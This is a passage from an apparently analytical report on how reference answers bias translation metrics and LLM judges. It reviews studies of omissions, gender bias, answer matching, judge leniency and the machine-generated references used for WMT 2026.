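*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns about such systems whether they use re-ranking with quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding. Deutsch and colleagues point out that a system that re-ranks can run a reference-free metric exactly as the evaluator will, while one that uses minimum Bayes risk decoding can only approximate a reference-based metric, by using its own candidates in place of the unknown reference.

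A reference should therefore offer some protection, which would explain why it helped MetricX-25 mainly when the 2025 ranking included tuned systems. But the protection was far from complete. For English–Czech, even with the reference, xCOMET ranked Laniqo, which selects its output with metrics, 15 places higher than the human raters did.

*FiRE* describes another possible case. CometKiwi ranked ALMA-13B-R, a translation model, near the top, but Gao and colleagues' own method gave it the second-lowest faithfulness score among six systems. ALMA's developers had used reference-free metrics, including a version of CometKiwi, to choose the translations it learned to prefer. ALMA may therefore have learned the metric's preferences, but Gao and colleagues' method is itself an LLM judge and may have been wrong about ALMA.

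Selection can also be mistaken for self-preference. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026) describes a translation system for classical languages that contains an LLM judge. In all 12 versions of the system, this judge scored the final output higher than a separate judge did, by 1.9 to 6.8 points. The paper calls the difference self-preference, but the separate judge may simply have been stricter. If the first judge helped choose the output, some of the gap would also come from selection, as in the example of systems A and B. Either way, reporting only the first judge's scores would have made the system look better.

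### Missing words

An omission is hard to mark because the output contains no wrong words. If a system translates the German sentence about the minister as "The minister resigned on Monday", everything in the output is correct, but "after the vote" is missing. An evaluator has to check the source to find the gap. The format for WMT's 2026 error-marking contest therefore has a field for omissions, separate from the list of marked passages.

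A metric might treat additions and omissions differently, because additions leave visible evidence. Machine Translate lists *QEbreak*, Maksim Silchenko's preregistered audit of this asymmetry, in the programme of the 2026 conference. Length bias could make the asymmetry worse. A metric that prefers shorter translations may penalise omissions too little, and a judge that prefers longer ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, may do the same with additions.

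A reference makes an omission easier to detect because it contains the missing words in the same language as the output. Against "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote", the shortened output gets a BLEU score of only 0.55. All its words match, so the whole loss comes from the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 8/5). An output that instead adds three invented words, "without giving reasons", scores 0.68. BLEU therefore penalizes the omission more than the addition, although both errors can be detected from the reference.

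### Distinctions that the source doesn't make

Some languages require a distinction that the source sentence doesn't make. In Indonesian, *kita* means "we" including the person addressed, while *kami* excludes them. If a company writes "We won the contract" to a rival that lost, the translation needs *kami*. A system that always writes *kita* would clearly be wrong, but a metric that receives only the English sentence and its translation can't detect the error.

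The subtitle of *Obligatory Slots*, another paper on the 2026 programme, by Luxshan Thavarasa and colleagues, describes this kind of failure, in which an output scored without a reference is not penalised for dropping a distinction that the source never made. As with the German pronoun for the hat, either a reference or the rest of the letter would reveal the mistake.

The reference helps only when the context shows which pronoun is correct. If nothing in the letter shows whether "we" includes the reader, the case is like the sentence about Ravi and Mohan from Gain and colleagues, and comparison with a reference that uses *kami* would unfairly penalise a translation that uses *kita*.

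Grammatical gender raises the same problem, and metrics may also score one gender higher. Giorgos Filandrianos and colleagues built GAMBIT+, a test set of translation pairs meant to differ only in the gender of a person's occupation, and report that QE metrics tend to score the masculine version higher. *FairQE* (2026) proposes using several cooperating AI agents to reduce gender bias in quality estimation.

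The Icelandic part of GAMBIT+ may exaggerate the bias. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found invented feminine words in it, including one for a female writer, and a pair of versions that differed only by "(fem.)". Masculine occupation nouns are also grammatically correct in Icelandic whatever the person's gender. A metric would be right to prefer a real masculine noun to an invented feminine one, so those pairs can't show bias. The paper calls for a more rigorous check of how common such errors are, and it criticizes only the Icelandic part of the test set.

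A single reference wouldn't reliably correct a metric's preference for masculine forms. If the source or its context makes the person's gender clear, a correct reference would help the metric score the right form higher. But if the gender is unknown, as in the *amigo* example, a reference from a translator who defaults to the masculine will reinforce the bias.

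## What happens when answers are marked with and without a reference answer?

A reference answer is most useful when a question has one right answer and the judge doesn't know it. It can do harm when it is wrong or when many different outputs would be good. A correct reply to "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" can differ from the reference only in wording, but a good summary of a news article can also mention different facts.

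### Correct answers that don't match

The strictest marking program accepts an output only if it is identical to the reference, apart from capitals and punctuation. A looser one searches for the reference anywhere in the output. ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between, and combines two fractions:

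P = shared words / words in the output

R = shared words / words in the reference

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "Mary Shelley", the three programs give these results:

| Output | Correct? | Identical to reference | Contains reference | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | yes | no | no | 0.80 |
| The English novelist Mary Shelley wrote it as a teenager | yes | no | yes | 0.33 |
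| Percy Shelley | no | no | no | 0.50 |
| Not Mary Shelley but Percy Shelley | no | no | yes | 0.50 |

The wrong answer "Percy Shelley", the name of the author's husband, gets a higher ROUGE-L score than the correct full-sentence answer. Searching the output for the reference answer accepts the correct sentence, but it also accepts an output that denies Mary Shelley wrote the book.

Human markers handle such cases with rules about meaning. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of LLM judges, told annotators to mark like a teacher grading an exam. Under its guidelines, if the reference is "December 20", "December" is wrong because it is too vague, and "December 20, in Paris" is right unless the extra detail is false. ROUGE-L gives both answers 0.67.

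The problem grew when language models began to answer in full sentences, as Ehsan Kamalloo and colleagues showed for question answering in 2023. In 2022, Tanya Goyal and colleagues found that people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of older systems, although scores based on reference summaries ranked GPT-3's lower.

### How matching changes scores and rankings

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 36 open-weight models and 15 benchmarks. They told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. A program extracted whatever followed those words and compared it with the reference, using exact match for multiple-choice questions, ROUGE-L for questions about a given passage, and a dedicated checker for mathematics.

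The researchers estimated which answers were correct by having a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, judge each output after reading the question and the reference. Eleven people labelled a sample, and their 3,212 judgements agreed with the model's 97.5% of the time. The table shows how far matching moved four of the 36 models from the results based on Nemotron's judgements, in percentage points of accuracy and in average number of places in the ranking.

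| Model | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | +0.3, up 6.2 places | −30.8, down 1.5 | −11.8, down 0.1 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1, up 1.3 | −18.4, up 6.5 | −30.4, down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | −7.0, up 0.7 | −29.7, down 7.2 | −15.2, down 0.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8, down 17.6 | −25.1, down 1.1 | −10.3, up 2.8 |

Gemma-3 4B rose six places in the multiple-choice ranking, although its score hardly changed, because other models' scores fell so much. Llama-3 70B rose in the ranking for passage questions despite losing 18.4 points, because most other models lost more.

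Some of these losses come from ignoring the required format rather than from reference bias. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points in mathematics, 29.0 of them because the program couldn't extract a final answer from its replies. Changing the reference would not have recovered those 29.0 points. On multiple choice, by contrast, Qwen-3 32B lost only 0.5 points to failed extraction and 23.3 to extracted answers that didn't match the reference. The Gemma-3 models followed the format almost perfectly on passage questions but still lost between 12 and 31 points, often because their answers were wordier than the reference.

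Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model on about a million of Nemotron's verdicts, as a low-compute replacement for matching. From the question, the reference and the output, it predicts whether the output is correct.

| Questions | Matching | Small model | Small model, only where extraction fails | Small model without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
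| About a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% | 75.2% | 84.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

These percentages measure agreement with Nemotron, so they partly reflect how well the small model imitates its teacher. The third column supports the view that comparison, rather than extraction, causes most of the difficulty with passage questions. The last column suggests that the reference alone is often enough, but if the reference is "1818" and the output is "the early 19th century", the correct mark depends on whether the question asked for a year.

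### When the judge disagrees with the reference

An LLM judge can recognise that Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley and Mary Shelley are the same person. But its own knowledge of who wrote the book may conflict with the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts on purpose. They replaced the reference with a wrong answer for about 1,000 questions from each of NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and for 452 questions from FreshQA.

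In a random swap, the wrong answer came from another question in the same collection and was of the same type, such as a person's name. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 invented a believable one. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence output for the original answer and another for the wrong one. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the random swap changed Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The judge's task is to mark against the reference it receives, so the right verdicts are:

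| | Output names Shere Khan | Output names Bing Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Shere Khan | correct | incorrect |
| Reference: Bing Russell | incorrect | correct |

A judge's accuracy with each reference is the average of the two cells in that reference's row. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy six of the 13 judges lost when the false answer replaced the true one as the reference.

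| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 5.3 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

With random swaps on SciQ, a collection of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 49.8%, about what guessing would give, because it rejected most outputs whether or not they matched the false reference. It correctly rejected 85.5% of the outputs that contradicted the reference, but accepted only 14.0% of those that matched it. This is what would happen if it required an answer to agree with both the reference and the facts. The small reasoning model Qwen-3-4B-think accepted too many outputs instead. It accepted 92.7% of those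 that matched the false reference, but also 76% of the true answers that contradicted it.

Several results suggest that the judge's own knowledge causes the loss. The loss almost disappeared when the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question. Swapping in a famous person caused larger losses than swapping in an obscure one. Judges also followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly than on facts that never change. The last result makes the problem less worrying in practice, because a correct reference would contradict what the judge knows mainly when a fact has changed since the judge's training.

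Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. Averaged over the four collections, it lost this many points:

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| With worked examples of swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Asked to reason before the verdict | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Several rounds of reasoning and a majority vote | 41.1 | 5.7 |

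A firm instruction helped most with random swaps, and reasoning helped most with plausible ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge instead of the reference. In the *Jungle Book* case, its reasoning gave Shere Khan as the correct answer.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't solve the problem, which they call a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. Their GPT-5 results are hard to reconcile with this conclusion, since the model's largest loss in any test was 2.8 points. The version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason also lost far less than the ordinary one. Larger models in the same older family were not reliably better, but that is little evidence about newer judges, and the four prompts were tested only on GPT-4o.

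### When the judge can't answer the question

The swapped references were false, so a judge that ignored them was often factually right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) instead compared judges' marks with whether the answers were actually correct. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions. Six language models answered all 200. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting any answer with a mistake as wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of cases on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

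Five of the six models then served as judges. Each marked the answers with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human answer as the reference. The table shows their agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It separates the questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
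|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a human reference, the judges were poor at marking questions they couldn't answer. With one, GPT-4o's agreement on the same questions rose from 0.16 to 0.81 (last column), so the problem wasn't simply that those questions are harder to mark. A good reference could also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references marked better than the much larger GPT-4o did without a reference or with its own answers as references.

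Letting a judge write its own reference helps little because the reference usually repeats the judge's mistake. When GPT-4o chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a question it had got wrong, its own reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, while the human reference raised it to 0.83. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had likewise found that a model could accurately mark answers to a question it had got wrong, as long as it had the reference.

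What matters most is whether the reference is correct. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the human references so that they kept their style but reached a wrong answer. They also tried references from unrelated questions, and answers by GPT-4o that annotators had confirmed as correct. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together agreed with the annotators as follows:

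| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, confirmed as correct | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference did much more damage than an irrelevant one, because it led judges to reject correct answers. Lee and colleagues would count many of those rejections as successes, since the judge followed the reference. Following the reference is right when someone is checking answers against an official rule, but a developer measuring how often a model is right benefits from a judge that can overrule a faulty reference, as some of the judges occasionally did.

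Faulty references aren't rare, either. MT-Bench came with GPT-4's answers as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these 40 answers had a wrong result or invalid reasoning, and rewrote those 15 before the experiment.

The study probably overstates slightly how well the human references work. The annotators saw those references while marking, so an error in one would have misled both the annotator and the judge, and their shared mistake would have counted as agreement. The effect is probably small because most of the questions had definite answers and the annotators could consult other sources. GPT-4o's confirmed answers, which were not the annotators' answer key, also worked nearly as well as the human references.

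### Wrong answers that sound right

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) first tested what judge models knew about a task and then had them mark answers with and without a reference. Across three languages, the judges tended to err by accepting wrong answers when they had no reference. In the most extreme case, adding a reference reversed 85% of the verdicts. The changed verdicts were generally right when checked against a sample of human judgements.

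*Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes a similar leniency in judging feedback on students' faulty programs, where several outputs can be valid. Judges were good at recognising correct feedback but had a strong bias towards approval. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, as some do with their own translations. The difference was largest when judges had no reference or used their own answer as the reference, and human references reduced it.

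A simple calculation shows what leniency does to a comparison. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. A system that is right on a share q of the questions then gets a score of

q + f(1 − q)

If f is one half, meaning the judge accepts half of the wrong answers, a system that is right 80% of the time scores 90%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 80%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 10, but the order is still correct. Suppose the weaker system writes more convincing wrong answers, and the judge accepts 80% of them. Its score rises to 92%, and it overtakes the better system. This isn't reference bias, because no reference is involved, but it can also rank systems in the wrong order.

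The gain from a reference is smaller in some studies. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers a study of six languages in which the best judge reached a kappa of 0.69 to 0.75 with reference answers and 0.63 to 0.68 without them.

### Tasks with many good outputs

For a request such as "Write a polite refusal to this invitation", a reference is only one example of a good output. Judging without one is also difficult. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated replies to 5,000 prompts. The ratings changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, because most replies look good on their own.

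Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether a reference helps a judge choose the better of two outputs. They used five collections of human preferences, covering ordinary instructions, deliberately deceptive cases, conversations and summaries. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 weaker open models acted as judges. Each judge compared every pair twice, once in each order.

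The researchers wrote two prompts that explain how to use the reference. With RefEval, the judge chooses the output that follows the instruction better. This prompt presents the reference as a correct and successful example, instructs the judge to check the outputs' facts against it, and discourages content that goes beyond it. With RefMatch, the judge chooses the output more similar to the reference in meaning and style. The table shows how often the 11 judges chose the output that people preferred.

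| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt | no | 72.3% |
| Earlier prompt with little guidance on using the reference | yes | 74.0% |
| Shi and colleagues' own | no | 73.7% |
| RefMatch | yes | 77.7% |
| RefEval | yes | 79.1% |

Shi and colleagues report that RefEval gains 6.8 points over the earlier prompt. The fairer comparison is with their own prompt without a reference, and there the gain is 5.4 points. Adding a reference with little guidance produced a much smaller gain.

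Weaker judges gained the most from RefEval. It raised Mistral-7B's score from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen-2.5-14B's fell slightly, from 83.3% to 82.4%. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, it scored 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch, compared with 86.8% without a reference. Apparently, resemblance to a good example is a useful clue for judges that can't assess the outputs well, but a poor substitute for a stronger judge's own assessment.

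RefMatch is designed to reward the kind of resemblance that causes reference bias, and RefEval also rewards it to some extent by discouraging extra content. The annotators in *Judging the Judges* would have accepted extra content if it was true. As with translation metrics, a better average doesn't rule out bias, and the judges may have favoured outputs that sound like GPT-4o.

Better references helped strong judges too. On the deceptive cases, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% using RefEval with references it had written, and 88.4% after people corrected some of those references. Weak references could still help a judge with room to improve. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 80.3% without a reference to 83.4% with references written by Tulu-2-7B, a much smaller model.

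Shi and colleagues also tried several references for each prompt, from different leading models. The judge compared the two outputs once with each reference, and the majority verdict counted. On four of the collections, this raised RefEval's accuracy from 78.2% to 78.9% and RefMatch's from 77.0% to 77.9%. Putting three references into a single judge prompt gave only 76.2% or 74.8%, depending on the instructions. Voting may have helped so little because the models write in similar ways and make similar mistakes, so another reference adds little new information.

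The researchers also used RefEval to train models. Each model generated several replies to every prompt, judged them, and learned to prefer its best reply to its worst. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares replies with GPT-4's, Llama-3-8B scored 73.1 when trained by judging its own replies with references by DeepSeek-V3, and 67.5 when trained by judging them without references. The references substantially improved both trained models in coding and mathematics, where answers are often checkable. One of the two gained much less in creative tasks.

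### A reference summary next to the article

A correct reference can make judging worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for factual errors in news summaries and varied only what the judges were shown. Showing a judge the article improved its precision, the share of the errors it reported that were real. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that improvement. For example, if the article had raised precision from 40% to 60%, the reference would have lowered it to about 44%.

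A likely reason is that a summary leaves out most of the article, so the judge may mistake a true detail for an invention when the reference omits it. With only the reference, the judge did no better than with neither the reference nor the article (balanced accuracy of 0.552 compared with 0.565, where 0.5 is chance). A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

The 82% is uncertain because another language model decided whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked. When a second model repeated this step on a sample of the news summaries, it accepted about 20 percentage points fewer matches. The result is compatible with Shi and colleagues' finding that their weaker judges chose the better of two summaries more often with a reference (74.5%, up from 71.0%), because choosing the summary that people prefer is a different task from finding a false statement. In that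 task too, the reference did not help GPT-4o.

### When a reference corrects more error than it adds

Let a be the share of outputs that a judge marks correctly without a reference, c the share with a correct reference, and w the share with a wrong one. If a share r of the references is wrong, the judge's accuracy with references is

(1 − r)c + r·w

As long as c is larger than w, this is better than a when

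r < (c − a) / (c − w)

Suppose a judge marks 90% of outputs correctly when given a correct reference and 50% when given a wrong one. On questions it can't answer itself, it marks 60% correctly without a reference, so references help if fewer than 75% of them are wrong. On questions it can answer, it marks 85% correctly without a reference, so references help only if fewer than 12.5% are wrong. In the MT-Bench sample, 37.5% of the references were wrong. At that rate, the judge's accuracy with references would be 75% on both kinds of question, which is 15 points higher than without them on questions it can't answer and 10 points lower on questions it can.

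In open-ended tasks, c can be lower than a, because even a flawless reference may lead the judge to mark down good outputs that differ from it. The reference then doesn't help, however low the error rate. Kumar and colleagues' news summaries appear to be such a case, since the article already contained everything the judge needed to check the facts.

A developer can estimate these quantities for a particular judge and task instead of assuming them. Kranti and Vajjala recommend marking a sample with references before relying on a judge without them. If people also mark the sample, the developer can see how often each method is right and, by comparing the results for each system, whether the remaining errors favour one system.

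## Can the reference be repaired, replaced or combined with a reference-free score?

Evaluators can pay for better references, collect several, correct existing translations, have machines write references, or combine scores made with and without a reference. Each of these can improve agreement with human raters, but each leaves some bias in place or adds another. For example, in a test on part of the data, scoring against the machine-written references for WMT's 2026 texts ranked systems about as well as scoring against human references, but GPT-5.5, which wrote 23% of the machine-written references, came first when scored against them and only eighth with human raters.

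### Better references, and more of them

*Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) used English–Czech news sentences from WMT's 2020 contest, each with four human translations. Two translations came from ordinary agencies, one from a high-quality agency, and one from translation scholars who aimed for the best translation possible. For each reference, the table shows the Kendall correlation between metrics and human raters on single passages, counting only pairs of outputs whose human scores differed by more than 25 points. A correlation of 0.15 means the metric put about 57.5% of these pairs in the right order.

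| Metric | Agency 1 | Agency 2 | High-quality agency | Scholars | Average score over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.082 | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.103 | 0.134 |
| chrF | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.147 |
| BLEURT | 0.159 | 0.156 | 0.199 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| COMET (2020) | 0.172 | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.181 | 0.189 |

The reference-free version of the 2020 COMET reached 0.171. Using the first agency's translation as the reference raised this by almost nothing, and using the best single reference raised it by 0.014.

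The scholars' translation was the best and most expensive of the four, but the high-quality agency's worked better as a reference. Zouhar and Bojar explain that the scholars often restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which left fewer matches with the systems' more literal output. This seems to contradict Freitag and colleagues' 2020 finding that heavily paraphrased references improved BLEU's ranking of systems. The two results could both hold if restructured references make scores for single passages noisier but favour literal systems less, because averaging over a test set reduces the noise but not the bias. Zouhar and Bojar had too little data to rank systems, so their study can't show whether this explanation is right.

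Low quality may not fully explain the first agency's poor result. Zouhar and Bojar mention earlier evidence that this agency had largely post-edited the output of one of the competing systems, so its reference may have favoured that system.

Metrics that count words or characters gained the most from having several references. BLEU's correlation rose from 0.109 with the best single reference to 0.134 with the average over all four, while COMET's rose from 0.185 to 0.189. In a further test that drew references at random from a larger pool, adding more than about seven brought negligible gains.

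The evaluator can average the scores from several references or keep the highest. The sentence about the minister shows the difference. "On Monday the minister quit after the vote" is correct, and "The minister resigned on Sunday after the vote" is not. The table gives the share of their word pairs that each of two references contains:

| Output | "The minister resigned on Monday…" | "On Monday, after the vote…" | Average | Highest |
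|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday the minister quit after the vote | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| The minister resigned on Sunday after the vote | 5/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 5/7 |

Averaging removes the wrong output's lead, but keeping the highest score preserves it. Neither puts the correct output ahead, because no reference contains "quit".

Averaging also can't remove a preference that all the translators share. Suppose the advantage that a reference gives to system A has two parts:

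advantage with k references = shared part + average of k individual parts

If the individual parts vary between translators with a standard deviation of 2 points, their average has a standard deviation of 1 point with four references and about 0.76 with seven. A shared part of 1 point, for instance from all the translators staying close to the source's word order, remains 1 point however many references the evaluator uses. Paraphrased references are meant to reduce this shared part. Their slightly lower accuracy is avoidable, because when Freitag and colleagues chose the better-rated of two paraphrases for each sentence, raters scored the resulting reference above either ordinary translation.

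References cost money, so Zouhar and Bojar wrote a program to divide a budget between better references and more references. It starts with the cheapest translation of every passage, then repeatedly adds another reference or replaces a cheap one with a better one until the money runs out. With two or three times the minimum budget, better translations of some passages helped more than a second cheap translation of all of them. With more money, several references per passage became worthwhile. The program relied on quality values that they had set after seeing which references worked best on the same data, so another evaluator would have to guess these values and might do worse.

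### Letting an output beat the reference

With most reference-based metrics, nothing can score higher than a copy of the reference. Noh, Oh and Jung (2024), in *Beyond Reference*, remove this ceiling with a second score called RESUME, which measures how much better or worse the output is than the reference:

corrected score = M(h, r) + residual

Here M(h, r) is the ordinary score of output h against reference r. The residual is positive if the output is better than the reference and negative if it is worse. Suppose the reference has "May" where the source has "March", and an output with the right month scores 0.90. A residual of 0.15 raises that score to 1.05, above the 1.00 that a copy of the faulty reference would get. Noh and colleagues report that adding the residual improved agreement with human judgement for both passages and systems.

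The correction works best for outputs that are better than the reference. An equally good output that is worded differently should get a residual of 0, so if M takes 0.10 off for its wording, its corrected score is still 0.10 too low. To remove reference bias, the residual would have to compensate for wording as well as quality, and the model that estimates it can have its own biases.

### Correcting an existing translation

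How post-editing affects bias depends on whose translation the editor corrects. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* explains that the WMT24++ post-editors started from human translations. No competing system therefore supplied the wording, but the references can still reflect the first translator's habits.

Zouhar and Bojar tested this kind of editing too. Corrections by professionals raised the metrics' average correlation by 0.025 for the first agency's reference but by only 0.002 for the scholars'. Corrections by people who knew both languages but had no translation training raised it by 0.011 to 0.019 for all four references. For the two best references, these corrections helped more than the professionals', which is another sign that a better translation isn't always a better reference.

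If the editor starts from one system's translation, that system gains an advantage unless every system gets its own corrected version, as in Ma and colleagues' study of human raters. That design is fair but expensive, because an editor must correct each new system's output, and it loses the main convenience of a reference, which is that anyone can reuse it.

WMT nevertheless moved towards post-editing in 2026, encouraging the translators who wrote its references to post-edit machine output. It planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. For its contest between evaluators, WMT (2026) specified only post-edited and machine-made references.

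WMT's task descriptions don't give a reason. *In the Blind*, which several of the evaluation contest's organisers helped to write, points out that human references are expensive, slow to produce and hard to provide for more languages. The translation contest had grown from 16 language pairs in 2025 to 23, including small languages such as Ladin and Northern Sámi. In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues had also compared 11 ways of collecting translations and found that people and machines working together could match or exceed the quality of people alone, at lower cost.

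The 2026 ratings don't show that post-editing improved quality. *In the Blind* reports that human translations made from scratch had the highest average of all 44 entries. Post-edited translations came eighth when passages were weighted equally and second when documents were. The LLM judge FACET had instead ranked post-edited translations far ahead of those made from scratch. The gap between the two kinds in the raters' averages is uncertain, because the averages cover different sets of passages and only six language pairs had human translations. But the ratings don't support the low scores FACET gave to translations made from scratch.

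### How machines wrote the 2026 references

*In the Blind* describes how researchers made pseudo-references for 16 of WMT's language pairs, ten of which had no human reference. Seven models translated 3,277 documents. Two were closed (GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and five were open-weight, including Google's TranslateGemma and Tencent's HY-MT.

Five of the models used several prompts. The first was WMT's own instruction, the second added an analysis of the source before translating, the third added worked examples, and the fourth added a description of any accompanying video or screenshot. In total, 26 combinations of model and prompt produced about 80,000 candidate translations. MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET then scored every candidate without a reference.

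The first selection program ranked each document's candidates with MetricX and CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were Indonesian texts that the identifier mistook for Malay, but most of the rest were real failures. Each language had 198 documents, and 54 of the Kazakh references were in another language (usually Russian), as were 63 of the Belarusian references (usually Ukrainian).

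These metrics receive the source and the output but not the name of the target language, so a good Russian translation of an English text can score well even when the client wanted Kazakh. For one transcript of film dialogue, a Russian candidate scored higher on all three metrics than the Kazakh candidate that should have won, so no other weighting of the metrics would have put the Kazakh one ahead.

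Choosing the candidate that agreed best with other leading candidates reduced the number of wrong-language texts only to 87, because several candidates in Russian agree with each other. Having GPT-5.5 edit every chosen translation reduced the number to 19, nearly all of them the Indonesian false alarms. But GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98% of the documents to fix a problem that affected fewer than 5%.

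The researchers solved the problem at the selection stage instead:

selection score = z − 3p

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a candidate's MetricX score is better than the average for its document, and p is the identifier's confidence that the text is in the wrong language (0 if the language is right). For the film dialogue, the average MetricX penalty was 8.42, with a standard deviation of 8.21. The Russian candidate's penalty of 1.65 gives a z of 0.82, and the Kazakh candidate's 2.58 gives 0.71. The identifier gave the Russian candidate a p of 1, which lowered that candidate's selection score to −2.18, so the Kazakh candidate was selected.

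With this rule, the identifier no longer flagged any of the selected documents. The open-weight models supplied 55% of the final references and the two closed models 44%. GPT-5.5's editing became a repair step for translations with very poor MetricX scores and supplied only 29 of these references.

### What human raters made of them

The researchers entered their references in the translation contest, where people rated them like any other system's output. The quality of a reference depended heavily on which model had written it:

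| Reference written by | Passages | ESA score | Compared with the six strongest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | between 2.1 points lower and 0.9 higher |
| One of the open-weight models | 2,541 | 65.2 | 14.4 to 17.3 points lower |

Gemini's own entry averaged 82.8 on the first group of passages and 82.5 on the second, so the second group wasn't harder. The selection program had therefore often picked a poor translation when a much better one was probably available.

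This is the same problem as choosing the best of ten candidates with a noisy metric, since the winner tends to be one the metric overrates. The researchers relied on MetricX because it tracked the human rankings from 2025 better than CometKiwi or xCOMET. But on pairs of translations of the same passage, all three metrics agreed with raters only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *In the Blind* also warns that the models writing the candidates may have been tuned to the same families of metrics, as Shy-hunyuan-MT was in 2025.

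Even so, the machine-made references worked well for ranking systems. On 1,363 passages that also had a human translation made from scratch, chrF's ranking of 30 systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the human ranking when it used the machine-made references and 0.82 when it used the human ones. Raters had scored the machine-made references 5.7 points lower than the human translations of these passages, so the lower quality evidently did little harm to the ranking, at least with chrF.

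That test was possible only for language pairs with human references, so it provides little evidence about the languages that most needed machine-made ones. It left out Kazakh and Belarusian, where selection had gone wrong most often. A high overall correlation can also hide a large error for one system, and GPT-5.5's first place with chrF is probably an example. Confirming that GPT-5.5 ranked first because it wrote some of the references would require its chrF rank against human references for the same passages. The researchers published the origin of every reference, so others can leave out those that GPT-5.5 wrote and see whether its rank falls.

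### A judge that writes its own reference

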